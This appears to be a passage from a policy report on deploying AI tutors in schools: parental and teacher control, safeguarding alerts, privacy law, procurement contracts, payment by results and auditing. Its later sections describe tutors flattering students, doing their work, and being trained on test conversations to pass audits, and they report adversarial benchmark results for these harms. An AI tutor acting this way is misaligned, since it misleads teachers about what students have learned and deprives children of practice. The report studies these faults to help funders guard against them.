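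The tutor should follow the answer key on matters of convention. In history or literature, it should treat the key as one defensible reading unless the key gets a fact wrong.

### A parent wants the answers unlocked

A father whose daughter is crying over a worksheet may reasonably want the tutor to show her the solutions. But if he can unlock them, her teacher will get correct answers and assume that she understands. Other parents would routinely unlock everything, and their children would lose the practice.

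The father should therefore not be able to change the rule for work the teacher has set. He should be able to end the session without penalty to his daughter and send the teacher a note saying how long she worked and where she got stuck. He should decide the rule for extra practice he sets himself, although the tutor can warn him what copying does to learning. If a disability makes the usual hints useless to his daughter, the school should change her settings permanently so that he doesn't have to ask every evening.

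England's standards also support leaving this decision to teachers, since their rule on unlocking solutions mentions a teacher's approval but not a parent's. The objection is that the teacher may be asleep or busy when a student gets stuck. That is a reason for the tutor itself to give a full solution to a student who has tried and is still stuck, as in the procedure for choosing a reply, so that neither adult has to step in.

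### A parent objects to the curriculum

Suppose a mother doesn't want the tutor to teach her son evolution. In England, parents can withdraw children from religious education and, with some limits, from sex education, but not from science. American parents have more room to object on religious grounds. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with Maryland parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters.

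The school should decide whether a child can miss a lesson, because the law and the curriculum bind the school and not the tutor. If the school excuses the child, the tutor doesn't set that lesson. If the school refuses, the tutor teaches the child the same biology as everyone else. Either way, the tutor shouldn't tell the child that evolution is false or that scientists are divided over whether it happened.

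It is harder to decide what the tutor should do when a boy excused from lessons on evolution asks about it anyway. If he is seven, the tutor can say that evolution isn't one of his lessons and suggest that he ask his parents or teacher. A sixteen-year-old who needs the topic for an exam has a much stronger claim to a direct answer, because he is old enough to weigh it against what he has heard at home. On moral questions that families disagree about, the tutor can describe the main views without pressing the student to adopt one.

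### A student asks the tutor to keep a secret

Suppose a student types, "Promise you won't tell anyone, but my uncle hits me." The tutor must not promise. Statutory guidance in England tells school staff never to promise a child that they won't tell anyone about abuse, and a tutor should have no more freedom than a teacher to make that promise. It could reply, "Thank you for saying this. It can't stay secret, because an adult at school needs to help keep you safe. If you are in danger now, call 999." It should not ask for details, because trained people should do that and leading questions can damage an investigation.

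The Department for Education expects products to detect disclosures like this and alert staff. The school must enter its safeguarding lead's contact details during setup, and the product should confirm them before anyone can use it. High-risk alerts then go to that person within an agreed time. The department lists signs of distress that products should detect, including mentions of self-harm, phrases such as "no one will help" and a sudden rise in use at night. Responses are tiered, from pointing a student to suitable support pages to alerting the safeguarding lead. In every case the tutor should direct the student to human help and avoid language that suggests secrecy.

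In limited high-risk situations, ChatGPT for Teens sends safety notifications to parents instead. That makes sense for an account a family set up at home. In a school, the first alert should go to the safeguarding lead, who can find out whether home is safe before calling anyone there. If the uncle lives with the family, an automatic message to her parents might reach him first.

Most secrets that students tell a tutor don't warrant an alert. If a student confides that she hates mathematics or likes a boy in her class, the tutor should say that it can't promise secrecy and then return to the lesson.

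Too many alerts can also put children at risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 students have 20 conversations each in a term, and ten of the 20,000 contain a real sign of danger. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce nine real alerts and about 200 false ones. A safeguarding lead who finds that 19 out of 20 alerts are false may start to skim them. Real danger will always be rare among conversations about homework, so a developer should report how many alerts are false as well as how many children the detector misses. Alerts also need someone to read them. There may be nobody doing so at nine on a Saturday evening, and the tutor should not imply that there is.

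### A teacher wants full transcripts

Transcripts show where a student's reasoning went wrong, which a score can't do. A teacher who reads a few might find that half the class thinks a minus sign disappears when it crosses the equals sign. But a student may write about her parents' divorce in the same conversation, which she probably wouldn't choose to tell all her teachers.

England's standards address part of this conflict. Besides logging conversations, products must report to teachers on each student's "level of personal and emotional engagement", describing the kind of information the student shares but not its content. A report might read "several messages about family this week". The standards also direct suppliers to store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, restrict it to authorised staff and use it for nothing else. They don't specify whether a classroom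 teacher is authorised to read everything.

The best default is for the software to show the teacher all the mathematics, including wrong attempts and the hints that followed, but not personal passages. If she needs more, she can ask the safeguarding lead for a particular conversation, giving a reason, and the software can record who opens it. If the software can't classify a passage as personal or not, it should withhold the passage.

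Teachers are trained professionals, and students tell them worse things in the corridor, so some will object to not seeing the message. In the corridor, though, the student has chosen whom to tell. A report that mentions family trouble without any detail may also worry a teacher more than the message itself would, so she should be able to pass her concern to the safeguarding lead, who can read the message.

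### American law on consent and school records

An American school has less freedom to keep transcripts from parents. In schools that receive federal education money, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets parents inspect their child's education records until she turns 18 or enters college, when the right passes to her. Transcripts that a supplier stores for the school usually count as education records if they identify the student. The school must normally let parents see records within 45 days of a request, and it can't destroy them while the request is outstanding. A tutor in an American school should never tell a child that her parents can't read the chat. The school can protect her privacy by keeping less, for example by deleting routine conversations at the end of term.

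FERPA normally requires a parent's written consent before a school shares records. An exception lets schools share them with a supplier that does work school staff would otherwise do, if the school controls how the supplier uses the records.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, has long advised that a school can consent in the parents' place, but only when the company uses the data for education and not for its own commercial purposes. The commission proposed adding this to its rule but left it out of the amendments it adopted in 2025, so schools still rely on the advice.

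Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of those amendments. The amendments forbid keeping children's data indefinitely and add voiceprints to the protected information, which matters for tutors that process speech. Companies also need a parent's separate consent to share data with others unless the service requires sharing it, and the commission has said that training AI doesn't qualify for that exception. A school can agree to the tutoring on a nine-year-old's behalf, but it shouldn't assume that this lets the supplier share her conversations for model training.

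England's Department for Education gives parents a similar veto over students' creative work. It expects suppliers to get a parent's permission before using work by a student under 18, such as a story or an essay, to train models or improve products.

### A person who approves every message

Adults have the most control when one of them reads each reply before the child does. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* tested this in five British secondary schools over seven weeks in May and June 2025. The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, did mathematics on Eedi, an online platform. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a prewritten hint when they got the first question on a topic wrong, and 74 to chat with a tutor instead. They also randomised whether a human tutor wrote the messages in each chat or LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to approve, edit or replace.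 All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

| Result, adjusted for earlier performance | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts after changing at most a character or two, often an emoji. Students were clearly better at correcting mistakes with either kind of chat than with the hints. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The analysis counted only next topics that students reached on the same day, so it doesn't measure what they remembered later.

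The trial had no group that used LearnLM without supervision, so these results reflect the combined work of the model and the teachers. The teachers' most common reason for editing, which accounted for 44.3% of the changes, was to adjust the pace so that students didn't get exasperated. LearnLM tended to keep asking why an answer was right after a student had understood it and wanted to move on. Without the teachers, some students might have stopped replying. Google and Eedi ran the trial, and both now supply England's AI tutoring programme, so an independent trial would be valuable.

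Having tutors approve an AI's drafts doesn't save much labour. After the trial, six tutors taught colleagues who were pretending to be students, with and without LearnLM, until they couldn't keep up. With drafts to approve, they managed 3.5 conversations at once instead of 2.3, but each conversation took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9. This raised the number of sessions an hour from 35 to 41 and cut the cost of each by 13.6%, from about £1.00 to £0.86. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* calls this an informal test, and the simulated students are a poor substitute for a real class.

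If 30 students all needed help at once, a school would need about nine people to approve the messages. In *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, Kenney quotes the president of the Tutors' Association, who doubts that one teacher could look at every interaction in detail.

The model accounts for less than half a penny of the £0.86, and the supervising tutor for the rest. One supervised session a week for 36 weeks would cost about £31 per student, which many funders could afford, while the model alone would cost about 13p. But half an hour of supervised chat a week would cost around £180, even if every tutor were busy all the time. A funder with a million students will be tempted to remove the tutor, and this trial doesn't show how that would affect learning.

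### A person who asks the AI for advice

Tutor CoPilot leaves the human tutor in charge of the conversation. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to get three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for others or ignore them all. The student never interacts with the AI. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested it with a company that tutors by chat in a school district in the southern United States. They randomly gave half of the tutors access for about two months in spring 2024. The analysis covers 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 who were behind in mathematics.

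When tutors had access to the AI, students passed the short test at the end of 66% of sessions, against 62% without it. Students of the lowest-rated tutors gained most, rising from 56% to 65%, about the same as students of better-rated tutors without the AI. Tutors with access asked students to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise. Some of these tutors complained that the AI's suggestions were "too smart" for the children and needed simplifying.

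The end-of-year mathematics test, which Wang and colleagues had originally planned as their main outcome, showed no significant gain. The study was unlikely to detect one because it was short and students switched between tutors with and without the AI. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate the gain from a full year at 0.024 SD, which is very small. But the software cost only about $20 per tutor per year, so even a small gain might be worth having.

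Tutor CoPilot improves a school's existing tutoring but doesn't add more, because every conversation still needs a human tutor. A district with many inexperienced tutors should consider it before buying an AI tutor that works alone. A school with no tutors can't use it. That school could instead have a teacher approve a new AI tutor's messages for the first few weeks, or for its youngest students, and let the AI tutor work under the teacher's settings after that.

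## Writing the aims into grants and contracts

A supplier has to follow a funder's aims only if their signed agreement includes them. Before drafting the agreement, the funder must decide whether to pay for a tutor at all. It must then decide what to require, pay for and own.

### Whether to fund a tutor

In September 2026 New York City barred students from preschool to eighth grade from using generative AI in school for a year. The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The mayor argued that children need teachers and human connection, and need to work through hard problems on their own. Up to 50,000 high-school students can still use AI in supervised pilots with tight limits, such as 20 minutes a week for Edia, a mathematics coaching tool. The city allows exceptions for students with disabilities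 and those learning English.

Los Angeles announced a broader block the same day. It covers generative AI on district devices for all of the district's estimated 378,000 students (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. The district wants time to review safeguards and how classes use AI (K-12 Dive, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). Students can still use AI on their own devices.

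Miami-Dade, the third-largest US school district, began giving Google's Gemini chatbot to more than 105,000 high-school students in 2025. In WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025), first published in The New York Times, district officials argue that AI will affect every student's working life, that many teenagers already use chatbots and need guidance, and that a student stuck on calculus late at night could get help at once. Miami-Dade County Public Schools (2026) has since stressed equal access for students in every zip code. Staff spent months checking nearly a dozen tools for accuracy, privacy and fairness, which was sensible, but none of these checks measured learning. Staff chose Gemini partly because Google agreed not to train its models on what students typed.

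The Turkish experiment supports New York's worry that a chatbot can replace a student's own practice, and Miami is right that a ban at school won't stop teenagers from using chatbots at home. But neither a rollout to everyone nor a complete block will show whether a tutor works, because neither leaves similar students to compare. New York's pilots could show this if the city picks the classes at random. A funder that is unsure should find schools that want the tutor, buy it for a random half of them, and decide about the rest a year later.

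A district could also spend the money on human tutoring. With $1.5 million, it could tutor 1,000 students at $1,500 each, and they would each gain about 0.29 SD if the average result held. The same money could buy the Khan Academy package from the Tennessee trial for 100,000 students at $15 each, and they might each gain 0.06 SD. The software would produce far more learning in total, but $15 doesn't cover the staff and timetabled sessions that the trial relied on, and 0.06 SD won't do much for a child who is two years behind.

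A school that can't timetable the sessions, or has nobody to read safeguarding alerts, should wait.

### Rules that change during a contract

A funder's decision may not last. New York and Los Angeles both blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 but were moving towards allowing it by the following summer (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Chicago's school district dropped its plan to give high-school students Gemini this year but kept an AI-assisted reading and writing tool for younger children (Eng, 2026, *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*).

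Miami-Dade will have to change its practice too. *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Florida's Board of Education approved new rules in September. Under the rules, published in the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, every district must let parents choose whether their child uses an AI tool directly by July 2027, and must offer a comparable alternative without AI to children whose parents don't opt in. A district that pays for 105,000 licences in advance could need far fewer.

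Suppliers change their terms as well. In August Google opened Gemini to students of all ages. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) says schools were unprepared. In November Google reversed the default, so AI tools stay off until an administrator turns them on, according to NewsRadio WIOD's *Google Disables AI By Default In Schools* (2026). But schools that leave AI off also lose Google Search, which they have used for years. The Los Angeles school district was still reviewing that condition when Yu (2026) reported on it in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*

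### England's Pioneer Programme

England is paying for research before it buys any tutors. In April 2026 the government invited bids for its AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme, which offers up to eight suppliers £300,000 each. The tools are for students in Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15) and cover English, mathematics, science and modern foreign languages. The UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* sets out the main conditions:

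- Suppliers design the tools with teachers and test them in schools under teacher supervision.
- The tools follow the national curriculum and meet the Department for Education's safety standards.
- Each bidder shows how its product will help disadvantaged students.
- Nobody trains AI on students' work without a parent's permission.
- Suppliers report on the effects on students and teachers at the end of the pilot.

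The government hopes to offer successful tools nationally from 2027 and says they could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged students a year. It is also developing a national benchmark to check the models.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's tender notice, *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, required each supplier to have a product already in use with secondary-age students and to apply with three or four state-funded schools in England. In at least three of those schools, the share of students eligible for free school meals had to be above the national average of 25.7%. The partner schools also needed adequate inspection results and a combined total of at least 500 students in the two year groups. The eight contracts are identical and are exempt from the Procurement Act 2023 because they count as research and development. They don't include supplying tutors to schools,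 so the government would have to buy those separately.

The government will own the standard for AI tutors that it and the suppliers design together. Each supplier will own whatever prototype it builds.

In June the government chose Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity Tech, as Kenney reported. A few weeks later the list included PA Consulting but not Google, according to Schools Week's *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*. The government wouldn't discuss the negotiations but said it had "clear contractual standards". Whatever the reason for the change, a funder that insists on its terms should have another supplier ready.

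### Criticisms of the programme

Many critics think the government's AI tutoring plan is ahead of the evidence. The government cites an Education Endowment Foundation finding that tutoring can add about five months' progress, but Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, points out that the studies behind this figure were of adults giving students intensive support. The foundation's chief executive, Becky Francis, said the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy". The heads of two charities, Action Tutoring and Impetus, also asked for evidence or a robust evaluation. In December, *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reported that researchers still said the evidence was lacking.

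Tutors object that the plans provide too little human oversight. Teachers are also doubtful. Kenney's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* reports a union survey in which 14% of members in English state schools supported AI tutoring and 49% opposed it. Some said disadvantaged students needed a person, and some suspected that AI tutoring was a way to avoid funding schools properly.

Ben Williamson, who studies education technology, objects more broadly that a national standard treats AI tutoring as something to improve and spread, when people haven't had the chance to debate publicly whether they want it (summarised in Downes, 2026, *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*).

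The demand for evidence supports running trials, and the programme is a fairly cheap way to start. It commits £2.4 million before tax and doesn't oblige the government to buy anything. Its weakness is that suppliers brought their own partner schools and will report on their own products. A school that volunteers to design a tutor with its supplier will probably use it more than a school that receives it later. The government plans to add other schools, including some with less technology, and to run separate trials through its Edtech Testbed. It should use the Testbed trials to decide whether to buy.

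### Paying for the evaluation

A foundation that buys no tutors itself can still improve what schools buy by funding independent evaluations. In 2025–26 Accelerate, an American nonprofit, commissioned independent evaluations of AI tools that schools were already using. The evaluations cover about 21,000 students in fourteen states. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Accelerate promises to publish a synopsis of every study, including the disappointing ones, and says that the suppliers and districts agreed to be evaluated before they knew the results. Kenney (2026), in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*, describes a smaller counterpart in England, a £2.5 million fund for research on how AI affects learning.

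The promise to publish is the part most worth copying, because suppliers rarely publicise their failures. A government-backed pilot in England found most of their claims about their products "impossible to substantiate", according to *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026).

Accelerate's studies compare students who used a tool with similar students who didn't. This is cheaper than a randomised trial but less reliable, because the users may already have been more motivated. The approach also works only for tools that already exist. A funder that wants a tutor for Welsh-speaking children, for example, has to pay for development, and should then set aside part of the grant for an independent evaluation.

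### American grant rules and the EU AI Act

In a July 2025 letter to grantees, the US Department of Education said that American districts can spend federal money on AI tutors if they follow each grant's existing rules. The department recommends that educators stay in charge, that tools be accessible and that schools protect students' data, but the letter creates no new duties. Under older rules that still apply, districts must generally hold an open competition for large purchases. If they use the money Congress reserves for improving the weakest schools, they also need at least one well-designed study showing that the kind of program they are buying helps students. In August 2026 the department added that limits on devices are a local decision, K-12 Dive reports.

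The EU's AI Act is stricter, and since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A tutor in France therefore can't infer frustration from a child's voice, although it can respond when she types that she is fed up. Since August 2026 suppliers have also had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI.

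The act also classes a system as high-risk if it evaluates what students have learned, including when the results steer what they do next. That probably covers a tutor that estimates mastery and picks the next problem. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has been moving to postpone them to December 2027. A three-year contract signed now would still be running then, so it should require the supplier to comply at its own expense.

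### Sample clauses

A clause such as "The tutor shall be honest" is hard to enforce. A useful clause includes a measure that the supplier can't adjust and a remedy that the funder would use. The numbers below are starting points for negotiation.

| Aim | Clause | Measure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | The tutor gives no full solution to set work before a genuine attempt, but gives one when hints and an example have failed | 500 test conversations of each kind, with at most 10 failures in each | Supplier fixes it within 30 days, and 10% of the monthly fee is withheld until it passes |
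| Sycophancy | The tutor keeps a justified correction when a student merely insists, and withdraws a mistaken one when she shows why | 500 disputes of each kind, with at most 10 failures in each | As above, and use stops if it fails twice |
| Honesty | Reports of mastery match what students can do alone, and the tutor never claims to be a person or promises secrecy | 200 students just marked as having mastered a skill try a new question, and at least 82% get it right; no false claim in 300 direct questions | Supplier corrects the reports and tells teachers, at its own expense |
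| Time limits | Sessions end at the school's limit, and reminders go out only when work is due | Monthly check of the logs | Supplier turns the feature off in two days and refunds that month's fee for the students affected |
| Data access | The funder's evaluator gets complete logs without names, and the supplier doesn't train models on them without parents' permission | Delivery within 10 working days of a request; yearly audit of training data | Payment stops until the logs arrive; unauthorised training ends the contract |
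| Model changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice, with test results for the old and new versions; urgent safety fixes can go in at once | Version number in every log | School returns to the old version or leaves without charge |
| Exit | The funder can leave at 60 days' notice if the law or its policy changes, and keeps its records and unrelated services | Trial export of records once a year | Supplier gets the last 10% of the fee only after handing over the records and deleting its copies |

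The first two clauses test for opposite faults, because a tutor could otherwise pass by refusing every request or never changing its mind.

Chance affects whether a tutor passes. If the limit is 10 failures in 500 conversations, a tutor with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 1% chance of failing the test, and a tutor with a true rate of 4% has about a 1% chance of passing. But a tutor with a true rate of 2%, exactly at the limit, has about a 40% chance of failing. The contract should therefore allow one retest with new conversations before the funder withholds anything.

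Remedies should be in proportion to the fault. English courts won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest, and a funder that can only cancel will be reluctant to do so in the middle of a school year. A mishandled report of abuse, however, should let the school suspend the tutor the same day. If the supplier charges nothing, there is no fee to withhold, so the only remedies are to restrict the tool or stop using it.

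The clause on model changes can't keep an old model running forever, since the company that makes it may retire it. The supplier should have to say before anyone signs when the model will be retired. The exit clause would also cover the kind of bundling Google introduced in November, if Google agreed to the clause. A single district probably couldn't get Google to agree, but a state or a large group of districts might.

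Funders can also borrow wording from Florida's rule. Districts must require vendors to disclose a tool's known limitations in teaching and any independent studies of it, though districts can still approve a tool that hasn't been independently studied. They can't deploy AI that simulates friendship, or that uses human-like features to keep a student interacting. Tools must also keep records of students' conversations for at least 30 days so that parents can see them. An evaluator may need those records for a year, so a contract should set its own retention period and specify who can read them.

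A funder can go further and make the supplier list every claim in its marketing, with the evidence for each. *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education for 100,000 high-school students* (Valle, 2025), a post on Google's blog, describes Gemini's support as working like a personal tutor. Under such a contract, Google would have to support that claim with a study or remove it.

### Paying by licence, by active user or by results

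A school system that buys a £20 licence for each of its 10,000 students pays £200,000 whether 9,000 of them use the tutor or 500 do. Licences are simple and make budgets predictable, but once the supplier has the money, its main incentive is to win the renewal.

If the system instead pays £60 for each active user, and 2,000 students qualify, it pays £120,000. It no longer pays for unused licences, but the bill now depends on how the contract defines "active". If it means 30 minutes a month, the supplier earns £60 for a student who chats for half an hour and nothing for one who finishes her work in 25 minutes. That gives the supplier a reason to use the streaks and pleading reminders that the funder's other clauses forbid. A safer definition counts students who complete work their teacher set, with a cap on how much the supplier can earn from each.

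Payment by results comes closest to the goal, since the funder pays for learning. But nobody observes a tutor's true effect. An evaluation only estimates it, and the estimate depends partly on luck.

Suppose the supplier earns a £200,000 bonus if the estimated effect is above 0.10 SD, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.05 SD. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect. A trial that randomly assigns about 1,600 individual students would give roughly that precision, or better if it adjusts for earlier scores. The possible estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true effect. If the true effect is zero, the supplier earns the bonus only if the estimate is more than two standard errors too high, which happens about 2% of the time.

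| True effect | Chance of the bonus | Average cost of the bonus | Average cost at £10,000 per 0.01 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| 0.05 SD | 16% | £32,000 | £54,000 |
| 0.10 SD | 50% | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| 0.15 SD | 84% | £168,000 | £150,000 |

The last column shows payments on a sliding scale, which pays nothing when the estimate is below zero. This avoids paying £200,000 for an estimate of 0.101 and nothing for 0.099, but it pays more on average for a useless tutor, because every estimate that is above zero by chance earns something.

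Even under the stricter rule, some weak tutors would earn the bonus if there were many of them. Suppose that, of 100 suppliers' tutors, 40 have no effect, 40 have an effect of 0.05 SD and 20 have an effect of 0.15 SD. About 24 would earn the bonus, and seven of those would have a true effect of 0.05 SD or less. A trial with four times as many students would halve the standard error, so a tutor with an effect of 0.05 SD would earn the bonus 2% of the time instead of 16%.

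### Who bears the risk

A supplier whose tutor really adds 0.15 SD would still miss the bonus about one time in six. It might also miss it because schools cancelled the sessions, as they often did in Tennessee. A large company can accept that risk across many contracts. A small one may not be able to borrow against a 50% chance of being paid, so it will either not bid or raise its price. If a supplier had a 50% chance of receiving the whole £200,000 and otherwise got nothing, it would have to ask for £400,000 to expect the same income.

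The funder bears the opposite risk, of paying for gains that happened by chance. Students also bear a risk, because a child who spends a year with a tutor that doesn't work can't get that time back.

A fixed fee should therefore cover the supplier's running costs, and perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the total payment should depend on results. The school should commit to a minimum number of sessions, and if it doesn't hold them, it should owe the supplier an agreed part of the bonus. The evaluator should still count every student, because the funder needs to know what it got for its money.

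### Suppliers who choose easy students

A supplier can also earn a bonus by choosing whom it teaches. If it recruits keen students and the evaluator compares them with everyone else, they may score 0.10 SD higher even if the tutor has no effect. An ineffective tutor's chance of earning the bonus then rises from 2% to 50%.

The supplier can also inflate its results in subtler ways. It can ask to exclude students who used the tutor for less than an hour, most of whom were struggling or bored. If the contract rewards improvement since the autumn instead of comparing students with similar ones, the supplier can enrol those who did unusually badly on the autumn test, since many of them will do better next time anyway. It can also drill students on the questions it expects on the test.

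The funder can prevent most of this by settling the list of students before the tutor arrives, choosing at random who gets it, and counting everyone on the list in the results. In Florida, it should randomise only among children whose parents have opted in, because those families may differ from the rest. Someone other than the supplier should choose the evaluator and write the test. The funder can also pay more for gains among the lowest scorers, to give the supplier a reason to help students it would otherwise avoid.

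### What to own

Few funders should try to own the tutor itself. Los Angeles launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, but it later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). Even a successful tutor needs constant work as its underlying models change, and a school system is rarely well placed to do that.

England's division of ownership is sensible because a supplier wouldn't bring a mature product to a £300,000 contract if it had to hand over the improvements. The government gets the standard and what it learned along the way, and will share both through an online "reading room" so that other companies don't have to repeat the research, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's award notice. Companies that weren't among the eight can then compete for the later contracts.

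Under this arrangement, if a supplier goes bankrupt or triples its price, the government is left with only a description of a good tutor. A funder that pays for most of a tutor's development should ask for the right to use the prompts, settings and software if the supplier stops providing the tutor. An independent agent can hold copies until then.

Every funder should own, or have permanent rights to use, whatever it would need to change suppliers: students' records, teachers' notes on common mistakes, the test conversations and their ratings, and the evaluation results. It also needs the right to publish those results without the supplier's approval. It shouldn't share the full set of test conversations with suppliers, because a supplier that has seen them can train its tutor to pass.

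## Auditing how the tutor behaves

A contract can limit how often a tutor gives away answers or agrees with mistakes, but someone then has to measure how often it does either. This requires more than reading documents, because a supplier with an excellent honesty policy can still have a tutor that flatters children. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms, argued in written evidence to Parliament for independent audits of how systems behave in place of checks on paperwork. The institute carries out such audits, so it has an interest in promoting them, but its argument fits tutors well.

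| Stage | Who should run it | Access the contract must secure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before deployment | An evaluator appointed by the funder, after the supplier's own tests | Student accounts with the prompt and filters that schools will get, and permission to run thousands of conversations |
| Supervised pilot | Schools, with the evaluator observing | Transcripts, any drafts that teachers changed, and the time of every alert |
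| Sampling of real conversations | The evaluator, who draws the sample | Complete logs without names, including blocked messages and version numbers |
| Re-test after every model change | The evaluator | The old and new versions side by side, before the switch |

In England, the government may soon do part of this auditing centrally. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that it plans to certify products against safety requirements and may make the scheme compulsory if few suppliers join. Funders will still have to check whether a tutor teaches as the contract says.

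### What the public benchmarks measure

The quickest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run on a model. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests three skills with seven tasks. For subject knowledge, the model solves problems and breaks them into guiding questions. For understanding students, it judges whether a solution is right, finds the first mistake, and reaches the correct answer despite a student's wrong one. For teaching, it writes the tutor's next reply, once with a simple prompt and once with detailed teaching instructions.

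A small scoring model compares each reply with one that a human teacher wrote. Macina and colleagues tested it on 482 pairs of replies, each with one from an expert teacher and one from a novice, and it rated the expert's reply higher 84% of the time. General chat models chose the expert's reply less than 70% of the time. Skill at mathematics was a poor guide to skill at teaching. One model built for mathematics solved 88% of the problems, but its replies scored higher than the teachers' only 6% of the time. Those models are old now, but Shi, Ren and colleagues also found in *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) that leading models did well on tasks with checkable answers and worse at applying teaching principles.

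MathTutorBench covers only mathematics, has no conversations longer than ten turns and doesn't test safety. The SafeTutors benchmark, from Hazra and colleagues, covers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and divides harm into 11 categories and 48 narrower risks. Each of its 3,135 single questions pushes the tutor towards one kind of harm. It also has 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns in which the student's requests escalate. In one about the price of socks, the student first asks for an explanation and ends by saying she needs the tutor to solve the problem for her. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote.

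The table gives the results in mathematics for GPT-5-mini, the only one of the 11 tested models whose weights aren't public.

| Category | Example of the harm | Single replies | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Does the thinking for the student | 50% | 92% |
| Epistemic | States a rule without any reason or source | 36% | 31% |
| Metacognitive | Checks her work so that she doesn't have to | 66% | 96% |
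| Motivational | Makes getting the answer easier than understanding it | 34% | 94% |
| Developmental and equity | Pitches the help too high or too low | 20% | 80% |
| Instructional | Drifts from the aims of the lesson | 21% | 80% |
| Behavioural | Does the assignment when she asks | 50% | 90% |
| Integrity | Writes work she can pass off as her own | 21% | 87% |
| Informational | Gives a false or misleading explanation | 12% | 6% |
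| Reflective | Never has her weigh one idea against another | 47% | 92% |
| Pedagogical relationship | Encourages blind trust or dependence | 14% | 88% |

Across all the models and subjects, harm in the last category rose from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in conversations. Bigger models weren't reliably safer. In single replies, the largest model in one family did better than the smallest in only 17 of 33 comparisons.

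The student's messages were meant to provoke harm, and Hazra and colleagues had a model filter out those that didn't seem unsafe enough, so these rates don't describe ordinary homework. The conversations also used different requests from the single questions, so their length may not explain the whole rise. Some categories are demanding too, since a tutor can fail the reflective one by giving a clear, correct explanation and then stopping. The benchmark is useful for comparing two tutors under pressure, but a contract shouldn't use it to set a 2% limit.

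England's planned national benchmark will cover both teaching and safeguarding. Teachers are helping to write example classroom interactions and the criteria for scoring them, according to the government's page on *AI Classroom Tutors*. The benchmark is meant to check that the technology behind AI tools meets minimum standards before trials in schools. It is in its first phase, and the government says it isn't intended at this stage to tell schools whether a tool is suitable.

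None of these benchmarks can show whether an alert reaches a member of staff, and they show how a particular tutor behaves with its own prompt and filters only if someone runs them on that tutor. A funder therefore also needs its own test conversations. For the scoring guide, evaluators may be able to borrow from AIEOU, an Oxford group whose *Call for Submissions* invites examples of products that meet England's standards, fail them or fall in between.

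### Simulated students as test cases

An evaluator can test a tutor before any child uses it by having another language model play the student. The instructions might describe a thirteen-year-old who adds 7 when she should subtract it, writes very little and asks for the answer after two hints. The evaluator can repeat the conversation with every version of the tutor, and can have the simulated student disclose abuse to see how the tutor responds.

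Simulated people are usually easier to help than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 adults who played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulated customers cooperated more and gave more information at the start. When the software made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people objected. As a result, the software succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

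Scarlatos and colleagues found that models prompted to play mathematics students had faults similar to those of simulated airline customers. They asked for information too often and went off topic too rarely. Neagu and colleagues likewise found that simulated students followed a tutor's lead more readily than real undergraduates did.

Simulated students told to be difficult have the opposite fault. Those in SafeTutors keep pressing in full sentences for several turns, while a real child may type "idk" twice and close the laptop. A tutor's failure rate with either kind of simulated student therefore poorly predicts its failure rate in a school.

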